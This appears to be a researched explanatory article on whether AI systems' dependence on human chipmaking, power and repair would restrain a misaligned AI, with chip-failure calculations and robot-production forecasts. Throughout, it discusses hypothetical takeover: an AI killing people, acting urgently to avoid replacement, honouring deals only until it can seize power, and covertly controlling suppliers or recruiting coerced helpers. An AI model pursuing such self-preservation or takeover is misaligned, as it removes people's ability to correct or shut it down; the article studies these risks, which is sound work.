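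Some factories have come closer to copying themselves, at least in some respects. Freitas and Zachary described a plant that Fujitsu FANUC planned in Japan, where robots would make robots with only 100 people supervising. Those 100 didn't include the people who made the plant's chips or steel. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, made nearly every part of its cars, according to Freitas and Merkle, and even its own steel, glass and tyres. But it had only some of the machines needed to build another River Rouge, and at its peak it employed around 100,000 people.

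No known system smaller than world industry as a whole has completed the last stage with chips included. The lunar factory, the staged lunar industry, the probe and the Autofac exist only on paper. Even the parts list that the NASA team left undone would be valuable. It would take tens of thousands of hours, or at most a year's work for a few dozen people at 2,000 hours each, though a list that covered a modern fab and its toolmakers would take far longer.

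## Whether dependence on chipmaking would restrain an AI system

People still supply the chips and power that AI systems run on, and no one has built any of the proposed industries that could do so without people. Some writers on AI risk conclude from this that an AI system with its own goals would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, even if it cared nothing for people. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that extinction could come without warning, but much weaker reason to expect people to stay in control.

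### The AI Impacts argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as if everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". The research group AI Impacts replied in a blog post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), that both sides would lose such a conflict.

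An AI needs electricity, and people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. It also needs processors, which AI Impacts expects to last about five to seven years. People make the replacements, using a worldwide supply chain and skills that engineers learn from one another. An AI that killed everyone would therefore lose the people who keep it running. If it needs to survive to pursue long-term goals, it has a reason to keep people alive until it can replace them.

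A very intelligent AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but AI Impacts argues that until it had tried, it would be staking its future on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice it making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also try to recruit everyone with the right skills, but they are spread across the world, and winning them all over would be much harder than persuading a small, chosen group.

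Yudkowsky and AI Impacts disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both accept that an AI needs an industry before it can do without people, but they disagree about how hard it would be to get one. AI Impacts is discussing a catastrophe that starts from something like today's society. Yudkowsky's line ends a passage in which he argues that a capable enough AI would easily become "independent of human infrastructure". He gave a listener the same answer in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, saying that an AI might start by having people do things for it but would stop needing them once it had built its own factories.

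### How long existing chips would last

If the people who make chips died, an AI could run on existing chips while robots rebuilt the industry, provided that enough of those chips kept working until production resumed.

Some of the best public failure data come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 processors. The run had 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days, according to figures collected by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Faulty processors caused 148 of them, and faults in the processors' memory caused 72. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 percent of the processors in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year, which is also TrendForce's figure.

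If chips fail at random and nobody repairs or replaces them, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the yearly failure rate. With λ = 0.09, about 64 percent of the chips would still work after five years and 53 percent after seven.

AI Impacts' lifetime of five to seven years sounds much shorter, but it could be either a range or an average. If every chip failed within that range, all would work at five years and none after seven. If it is an average and chips fail at random, between 37 and 49 percent would still work after five years, and some would last for decades.

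| Basis for the failure rate | Failures a year | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One university cluster | Under 4% | Over 83% | Over 69% |
| Meta's processor and memory faults | 9% | 64% | 41% |
| Average life of 7 years | 14% | 49% | 24% |
| One failure per 50,000 hours | 17.5% | 42% | 17% |
| Average life of 5 years | 20% | 37% | 14% |
| Average life of 2 years | 50% | 8% | Under 1% |

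The rate of one failure per 50,000 hours comes from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. Meta's run gives almost exactly the same rate if all 419 interruptions are counted as processor failures, including those caused by software bugs and bad cables, so the rate probably overstates how often chips fail permanently. Even the 9 percent may be too high, because restarting or reseating a processor can sometimes clear a fault. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), an earlier Meta training run on 992 processors needed more than 105 restarts, about one every 14 hours. If every restart had meant a permanent processor failure, Meta would have lost over a tenth of the processors in about two months.

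The two-year average is the middle of a claim that processors in heavy use last one to three years. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the claim to an architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose name the publication could not verify. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, points to evidence against it. The American supercomputer Summit used more than 27,000 NVIDIA processors from 2018 to 2024, and he found no sign that its operators had to buy a second set. He also relays the university example, an online comment about a cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its processors in six years.

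All the rows use a constant failure rate, but electronics also wear out. Meta's data cover only 54 days, so they can't show how often its processors would fail in their eighth year. If the failure rate rose in proportion to age, and first-year losses were the same as in Meta's case, only about 11 percent of the chips would still work after five years.

Data centres often retire processors before they break. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes uneconomical once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. An AI with no customers could keep running such chips, though it would still prefer efficient ones if power was scarce.

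It might also need only a small share of today's chips. The time until a share m remains is

T = ln(1/m) / λ

At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, a tenth of the chips would be left after 26 years and a hundredth after 51. If chips were the only constraint, an AI could have decades to rebuild, much longer than AI Impacts allows.

### Power, cooling and repair

Power or cooling would probably fail before the chips did. Power stations need fuel, and Zuhair reports in *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a 'Black Swan' For Chips* that Taiwan's reserves of liquefied natural gas last only a few days. Dams and solar farms could run for longer, but somebody has to balance the grid and repair lines after storms. A data centre's backup generators typically hold a day or two of fuel. Cooling systems need working pumps and fans, and without cooling, processors shut down within minutes even if they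 still have power.

Suppose that, without people, each data centre loses its power or cooling after three months on average, and that these failures happen at random. After a year, 91 percent of the processors would still work, but fewer than 2 percent of the data centres could run them. Three months is a guess, but any similar figure would make the chips' own lifetime almost irrelevant.

Unrepaired servers also fail faster than their individual parts. H100s usually come eight to a server. If one dead processor disabled its whole server, only 49 percent of servers would still work after a year at Meta's failure rate, and 3 percent after five years. Software could reduce the loss by running a server on its remaining processors, or robots could combine the good parts of several broken servers. Network switches seem to be a smaller problem. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from the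 Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.051 percent of the switches that connect racks of servers had a critical error or crashed each month, or about 3 percent over five years.

Software already handles part of this work. During Meta's run, people had to intervene significantly only three times, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. But such automation keeps a job going mainly by restarting it on healthy machines, which works only while healthy machines remain. Google also uses an AI system to diagnose faulty hardware. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system cut production downtime by 18.3 percent on machines with graphics processors, but a person or machine still has to replace the faulty part.

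A small group of machines might avoid most of these problems. A few dozen square metres of solar panels and a large battery could power one B200, the 1 kW processor compared earlier with older chips. If an AI also had robots that could repair one another, the world's abandoned data centres would give it an enormous stock of spare parts. This is the best case for an AI surviving on existing hardware, but it assumes the AI has the robots whose absence makes it dependent. Cotra and Lee discuss this problem, and Lee gives the example of a robot that has to return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out.

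If the AI survived, it would also have to replace its chips. To do so, it would face a version of Lee's thought experiment in which every chip worker disappears, and would have to restart the abandoned fabs and their suppliers with only a few servers and robots.

### Whether people would notice the preparations

AI Impacts is probably right that nobody could secretly build a complete chip industry, but an AI might not have to build one, because companies have their own reasons to automate. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. People would see every step and might welcome most of them, so the visibility that AI Impacts relies on would help only if someone treated AI's growing independence as a warning.

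Automation by companies would also give an AI some of the practice that AI Impacts thinks it would lack. One reader of the post suggested that an AI might have years to learn repair and expansion in automated industry. People would still find it hard to tell when the last essential human job had gone. Cotra expects a period in which people do a few scattered tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are. An AI would be uncertain too, because a fab that runs for a month without staff may still depend on a pump factory that needs workers.

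Whether that uncertainty would restrain an AI depends on its alternatives. Let p be the chance that it could sustain itself after killing everyone, and q the chance that it would survive and keep its goals if it waited. If it cares only about surviving to pursue those goals, it does better to wait as long as

q > p

AI Impacts' argument works well when p is 5 percent and q is 90 percent. But q could be very low. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI that knows a new version will replace it might act urgently, even if it weren't certain its plan would work. If q were 1 percent, acting on a 5 percent chance would be the better bet. As industry automates, p rises, which gives an AI with time to spare another reason to wait but also weakens the restraint over time.

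### Extinction and loss of control

If dependence works as a restraint, it gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive. Those people could still lose the ability to decide what the AI does or to switch it off, which is what writers on AI risk usually mean by loss of control.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, studied only human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he lists four things an AI would need to cause it: the aim, control of the necessary physical systems, human help, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need this last ability because small groups of people would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if it couldn't.

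The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI could take control from humans much more easily than it could kill them all. Conquerors have seldom killed everyone they went on to rule. Once in control, the reply argues, an AI could cause extinction at any later time. On this view, dependence on chipmaking may only delay extinction until the AI has the industry it needs.

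An AI system could keep people alive because they are useful without giving them any say. In the Bankless session, Yudkowsky says people keep cows partly because cows turn grass into meat, which engineers can't yet do, and he expects a superintelligence to have no such need of people. But cows have no influence over the farm even while farmers need them. Fab workers have more power than cows because they can refuse to work, as Samsung's staff did in April 2026, but that power depends on their being hard to replace and free to stop.

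*The Silicon Leash*, a post by the blogger dnhkng, is more optimistic about the same dependence. It argues that a superintelligent AI would need human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years, while people would need a way out of the mass unemployment that AI had caused, so neither side could safely break with the other. Part of its evidence is that TSMC gets far better yields than Samsung from the same ASML machines, which suggests that TSMC's staff hold much of the necessary knowledge.

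The difference in yields is good evidence that this knowledge matters, but it doesn't show that an AI would need 10 to 20 years to acquire it. The post also treats next-generation chips as essential, but an AI whose only goal was to keep running could use replacements for the chips it had, or larger numbers of 28 nm chips.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a useful AI too weak to overpower people might reach a deal with them, but expect a self-preserving AI to honour it only until it could take over. They compare this to the peace between two nuclear powers, which is stable as long as each can destroy the other. If one side finds a way to win safely, the other loses its protection. An AI's dependence on human chipmakers protects people in a similar way, and automation gradually removes that protection. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a misaligned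 AI could control automated factories and grids much more easily than ones that need human workers.

People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or in which the supply chains that people need to live are no longer maintained. AI's need for chip workers would not prevent this, since an economy could provide for its remaining technicians and not for everyone else.

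People can also come to depend on an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if hospitals, banks and power grids rely on an AI, switching it off becomes very disruptive, even for people with the legal right to do so. It suggests keeping independent backup systems and human experts, and rehearsing the change to manual operation. Fabs are a good place to apply that advice, because a company that let its last experienced process engineers go would save money but lose expertise that was one of the main reasons people were necessary.

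Estimates of how likely loss of control is to cause extinction are guesses. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at around 25 percent and the average death toll at about half of all people, with the survivors disempowered. The estimate relies mostly on the possibility that an AI would care slightly about people or could gain something by sparing them. The paper argues that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. Yudkowsky answers that making an AI care a little is as hard as making it care completely. Dependence on people is only a small factor in the estimate, as a possible reason for the AI to keep human allies during a transition.

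### Moving to another technology

An AI could do without the entire chip supply chain if it found something else to run on. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines molecular machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria.

Living things are evidence for part of this idea. A bacterium makes all its own working parts from common chemicals and can copy itself in less than an hour, so a self-copying system doesn't have to be the size of an industry. Living tissue can also support intelligence on about 20 watts, as the human brain does. Yudkowsky also points to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which solved a problem that critics had doubted even a superintelligence could solve.

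The rest is conjecture, because nobody has built a self-copying molecular factory or a biological computer that can run a modern AI model. Yudkowsky relies on Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which analyses what molecular machines could do if someone built them. Designing a system of proteins that builds machines is also much harder than predicting a protein's shape.

When a bacterium copies its DNA, each copying enzyme reads about 1,000 letters a second, or 250 bytes. A B200 chip reads 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, about as much as 32 billion of these enzymes combined. A small flask of bacteria contains that many, so reading speed alone doesn't rule out biological computing. But the enzymes only copy what they read, and nobody knows how to make billions of cells carry out a single calculation together.

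Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly a superintelligent AI could close this gap. Cotra thinks it's hard to assign this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird. He says engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but not a machine that can land on a branch as energy-efficiently as a bird.

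Yudkowsky answers such doubts by arguing that a smarter mind would invent what people haven't. That may be true of designing the new machines, but the AI would still have to make them, find out why they failed and try again. AI Impacts' point about untested skills is therefore stronger here than for ordinary chipmaking, because an AI relying on a new biological technology would have nothing like the years of records it could learn from in a working fab.

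### An AI that doesn't care or misjudges its needs

Dependence on chipmaking can deter an AI only if the AI values its own future. AI Impacts accepts this and notes that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. But AI Impacts thinks an AI might still act like a person who commits murder-suicide.

Dependence on chipmaking would restrain an AI only if the AI also judged that dependence correctly. Another reader of the AI Impacts post imagined an accident, more like a nuclear meltdown than a war, in which a fairly weak AI disrupts computing, communications and power without thinking through the consequences, and later finds that nobody is left to do the maintenance it needs. A more capable AI should be less likely to make this mistake, so this danger might come earlier than the deliberate takeover that most of the debate is about. The restraint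 would also have to work on every AI able to do such damage, because one that misjudged its needs could destroy the industry the others relied on.

One version of the argument doesn't depend on the AI's motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's claim that if civilisation collapsed, an AI that still relied on human infrastructure would die out and some people would survive. This would hold even if the AI were suicidal or mistaken, as long as its machines failed before it had killed everyone. The argument is a reason to think humanity would survive, but the collapse could still kill billions of people.

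## Forecasts of AI systems that need few or no human workers

If an AI system spares people because it needs their labour, that protection lasts only until machines can do the work. Forecasts of when this might happen differ by decades. The main disagreement is about how good robots' hands are, how often robots fail, how fast factories can build them, and whether companies will install them everywhere that people still work. Forecasters disagree less about how soon AI will be clever enough.

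### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought AI systems could probably keep going for centuries if a plague killed all humans in early 2036. In a debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

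Cotra's forecast of even odds within ten years corresponds to 6.7 percent a year if the annual chance is constant. Lee's forecast implies at most about 0.5 percent a year for the first 20 years, rising to about 2 percent a year for the next 30. Their annual chances for the near future therefore differ more than tenfold.

Neither Cotra nor Lee used a formal model. Cotra expects companies to automate software work and physical work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee draws on his reporting about robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where the company Starship delivered lunches with small wheeled robots. The robots worked well and seemed to need no technical breakthrough, but they are still far from common. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back. He also cites the robotaxi company Waymo, whose software handled 99 percent of situations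 a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

These cases are good evidence that a working prototype can take more than a decade to spread. They may be a poor guide to fabs, where the profits from automation could be much larger. Lee doubts that the profits would be so large, because fabs have already automated most routine work and he isn't sure that people limit their output. TSMC's accounts partly support him, since pay and benefits take only about a tenth of its revenue. Cotra replies that automation would let companies build more fabs at a time when AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. The Arizona fab, which needed more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan, suggests she is right about expansion.

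### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's later post on Planned Obsolescence divides automation into three levels. These levels can be expressed using a sector's output when people and AI both work (Y), when only AI works (Yₐ), and when only people work (Yₕ).

| Level | Condition | What it means for AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Yₐ > 0 | Without people, machines would still make some chips and power, however slowly |
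| Parity | Yₐ > Yₕ | Losing all the people would cut output less than losing the AI |
| Supremacy | Yₐ > Y | Output would rise if people stopped taking part |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters produce nothing without people. Yet removing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent. The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100 percent because each makes the other more productive. Chess has passed supremacy, since a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner.

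Parity in chipmaking makes sense only if "AI" excludes ordinary machinery. Nobody can make a modern chip by hand, so if removing the AI also meant removing the lithography tools, Yₕ would be zero and AI would reach parity as soon as it reached adequacy. Adequacy also needs a specified duration, because running unattended for one night doesn't show that a fab could run that way for a month.

An industry could be adequate without being self-sufficient. If it makes R processors a year and a fraction λ of the working ones fail each year, the number in use settles at

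N = R / λ

If 9 percent of processors failed each year, as in Meta's training run, an unattended industry that made 10,000 a year could sustain about 111,000. If an AI population started with a million processors, its stock would shrink towards that number, so it couldn't keep making more copies of itself.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years. Parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, around 2030 or 2031. She expects the resulting AI systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her January forecast of self-sufficiency by early 2036 would leave about five years for this stage, where Lee expects the longest delays.

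Supremacy in AI production would come well after bare self-sufficiency. Cotra argues that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world.

### A forecast from language models

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, reached a much later date by asking language models. Yamakawa worked with ChatGPT to list 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive without people. They fall into five groups: maintaining and copying hardware, managing resources, sensing, learning, and communication and cooperation.

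Versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then rated the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years at most) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each one under four conditions: with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space.

In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased. For AI systems alone on Earth, two of these runs put many of the technologies a century or more away. The other two put most of the technologies several decades to a century away, but some, including self-replication, further off. Yamakawa concluded that full independence from humans would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology.

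The fifth run, the second of two with Gemini, reversed the order. The technologies came out as easiest for AI systems alone in space, which might manage most of them within a few decades. Yamakawa suggests possible reasons, such as plentiful solar power and fewer regulations. But neither answer deserves much trust, because a second run in a similar setting reversed the result. Yamakawa also warns against relying on such predictions.

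The list also has three entries on ethics but includes chip factories within a single entry on manufacturing. An AI population could survive without meeting human ethical standards, but it would need chips. The list is more useful for showing what self-sufficiency involves than for predicting when it will happen.

### A thousand people with earpieces

AI systems might be able to operate with very few people long before they could operate with none. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee accepted that AI could direct a whole society in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, if people tolerated it. But he thought this would take tens of millions of workers. He said that if a thousand workers were enough, the AI could instead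 use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

Cotra said she meant a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots. The people would do the leftover jobs, such as picking things up and putting them down in a nearly automated factory. Lee still disagreed, arguing that somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect fibres, and be at the mine in Chile when the robots can't finish the job. He didn't know whether this would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

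The number of sites gives a rough check on these figures. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so one post at each of the roughly 350 plants that might supply a fab directly would take 1,750 people, and one at each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers would take 25,500. Neither total includes mines, power lines or roads. A thousand people could fill only 200 posts, too few if every site needed someone present all the time. Reaching Lee's tens of millions would require many more sites or many more people at each.

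If a site needed a person for only 1 percent of the week (less than two hours), one worker could look after more than 20 sites side by side. Distance makes this difficult. Travelling between Chile and the quartz plants in North Carolina takes longer than most repairs, and a stopped plant can hold up others. An AI that planned a small industry could build its factories close together and stockpile materials such as quartz, but it could not do that with today's industry, which is the one Lee has in mind.

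Cotra's proposal also assumes that an unskilled person can do the work if an AI provides the knowledge. This is plausible for changing a filter, but much less so for work that relies on a technician's tacit knowledge of how a part should feel.

### From a million people to a thousand

Cotra wants to know whether AI systems need 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million people, because the ways an AI could take over depend on the number.

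| People needed | Share of the world's population | Workforce of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 | Eleven companies the size of TSMC |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | Slightly more than TSMC |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | Slightly more than Zeiss's chip equipment division |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | The crew that lived at GTA's Shanghai fab during the 2022 lockdown |

An AI that needed a million workers would need something like a small country, with farms, housing and some way to keep people working for years. It would probably have to control a government or keep most of the economy running normally. It could hardly do this in secret, and strikes would seriously threaten it.

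If chip fabrication needed 100,000 or 10,000 workers, a hostile AI might be able to keep itself running by controlling one large company or a few key suppliers. Most of the staff could do their usual jobs without knowing that their work supported the AI. Investigators would then have to look for unusual orders and changes of ownership as well as conspirators.

Cotra thinks that once the number of workers needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. A group of that size could live on stored food for a long time, so the AI might not need a working society.

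The skills required matter as much as the number. To get a thousand helpers, an AI would need to win over only one person in eight million if it could direct anyone with working hands. If the helpers had to be experienced chipmakers and all came from TSMC, it would need about one employee in 90.

### Building enough robots

Lee expects that once a humanoid robot has human abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years before the world has 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable robots like it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output is doubling every six months. At that pace, they would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation highly speculative because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers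 want the robots for research or marketing.

They then worked out which parts would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit comes from precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million planetary reducers, one type, each year. The humanoid in their calculation uses six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots a year if no other industry bought any. Output of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit.

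A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

Denain and Rivière imagined that robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They thought that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

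Suppose the AI industry needed ten million people in 40-hour jobs, or 400 million hours of work a week. A robot that did 100 useful hours a week at human speed and skill would replace 2.5 people, so four million robots would be enough. At 1.5 million to 3 million a year, building them would take about 1.3 to 2.7 years. The industry would need many more robots if they were slower than people, and Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people to do a task.

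| Robot's speed compared with a person's | Robots needed | Years at 3 million a year | Years at 1.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 million | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| One half | 8 million | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| One third | 12 million | 4 | 8 |
| One tenth | 40 million | 13 | 27 |

Even these times are too short if robots wear out or the AI industry doesn't get all of them. If each robot lasted two years, producing 1.5 million a year could never sustain more than three million, which is too few even at human speed. If Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people is right, the number of robots needed would also be much larger. But many jobs don't require a humanoid, and cheaper specialised machines could do some of them.

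Robots with better hands would need more reducers, the gears that are in short supply. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. At today's supply, tripling would reduce the limit from 500,000 robots a year to about 170,000. Warehouses can use robots with simple grippers, so the first surge in production might not supply robots with the hands needed for fab maintenance.

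Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is more optimistic about speed and expects costs to fall steeply. He starts with robots at about $100,000 each and perhaps 10,000 made a year, and considers it reasonable to assume that costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of production. Ten doublings would bring output to about ten million a year and the cost to about $11,000. But a falling price doesn't show how soon the factories and gears would be ready. Another reason Denain and Rivière's figures may be too low is that they leave out robots that build robots and any help from superintelligent AI.

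### Brains and hands

Cotra thinks the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. He points to the human hand's touch sensors and fine movements, and to the human body's ability to work for decades and heal small injuries. Collier mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what human hands feel. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars use laser scanners to make up for the limits of cameras.

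Forecasts for automating purely cognitive work are much shorter than Lee's 50 years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Some forecasters have since moved to even earlier dates. But the progress Redwood describes is clearest in software tasks with results that are easy to check. Progress may be slower in fabs, where experiments have to wait for wafers.

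In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots could pick items in warehouses with over 99 percent reliability, but most assembly work was still confined to laboratories. In the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a robot positioned the planks and a person drove all the screws. The main obstacle was coping with objects and places that weren't in the robots' training. In one of the better industrial results, the battery maker CATL claimed that humanoid robots plugged flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability.

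General-purpose language models turned out to be good at controlling robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model produced an impressive picture after five iterations.

The robotics company XDOF later tested AI models more systematically, having them operate two-armed robots in 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The tasks stayed the same while the model changed, so most of the gain probably came from better software. That supports Cotra's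 view that software was limiting what robots could do, though the robots still failed most attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) directly tested whether models can apply what they practise in unfamiliar settings. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid, practised each of ten tasks five times, and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The study did not test whether a robot's motors would survive the work.

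Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control system's odds of beating an older one called π0. Those odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Over the same three months, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

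AI systems are still weak at handling objects. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest reported in October, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. It could then lift the pot with the same simulated hands, so some apparent problems with hands are gaps in knowledge.

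### Four failures in a hundred

Google DeepMind has tested its robot models in a working factory. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new model for controlling robots. A humanoid running it and a companion model picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them for production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line.

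In other tasks, the new model closed a toolbox lid 93 percent of the time, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table 75 percent of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time. Its predecessor never managed to close the lid or sweep up the rubbish, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

At a 96 percent success rate and one action a minute, the robot would fail about 19 times in eight hours. If a person needed five minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after only about five robots. On the same assumptions, the four million robots in the earlier example would need about two million human helpers if each robot worked 100 hours a week and each person 40.

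| Success rate per action | Robots one person can look after | People needed for 4 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 5 | 2 million |
| 99% | 20 | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 200 | 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The one-minute actions and five-minute repairs are assumptions, but the table shows how reliability connects to Cotra's thresholds. Raising reliability from 96 to 99.99 percent reduces the workforce from the population of a small country to a group that could fit in a few large factories. Robots that recovered from their own mistakes would need fewer helpers, while Lee's scattered sites would need more, because helpers can't move instantly between them. The table also leaves out robot breakdowns. If an elbow motor fails every week, a person or machine has to replace it, however well the AI controls the arm.

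### Putting robots to work

Robots that can do a job replace workers only once companies install them, so Cotra's milestone depends on adoption as well as capability. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because its companies already automate as much of their work as they can.

That argument is most convincing for AI companies and large fabs. A small company that makes one chemical or valve has less money to spend on robots and less to gain from them. Cotra answers that AI companies could buy slow suppliers or take over their work, and that general-purpose robots would remove the need for special equipment for each job. She compares this to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Old equipment would still be a problem,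 because lithography machines from the early 1990s remain in use, and robots would have to repair them or fabs would have to replace them.

Lee expects companies to choose specialised robots that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and to hire a person for the rest. Such a factory could raise its output enormously and still need its few workers to keep running, so he treats humanoid robots as an early warning of self-sufficiency. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still filling gaps that machines couldn't. If cheap, reliable humanoids with even poor hands spread quickly, he would expect self-sufficiency sooner, because engineers could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them to use.

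Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made and the share of work in fabs and power stations that machines do. She said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would make her expect self-sufficiency through robots to come later. The gains of autumn 2026 show progress rather than stagnation, so they support the cognitive side of her forecast. They are much weaker evidence on Lee's concerns about cost and repair, which depend on how durable robots are over months and years of ordinary factory work.
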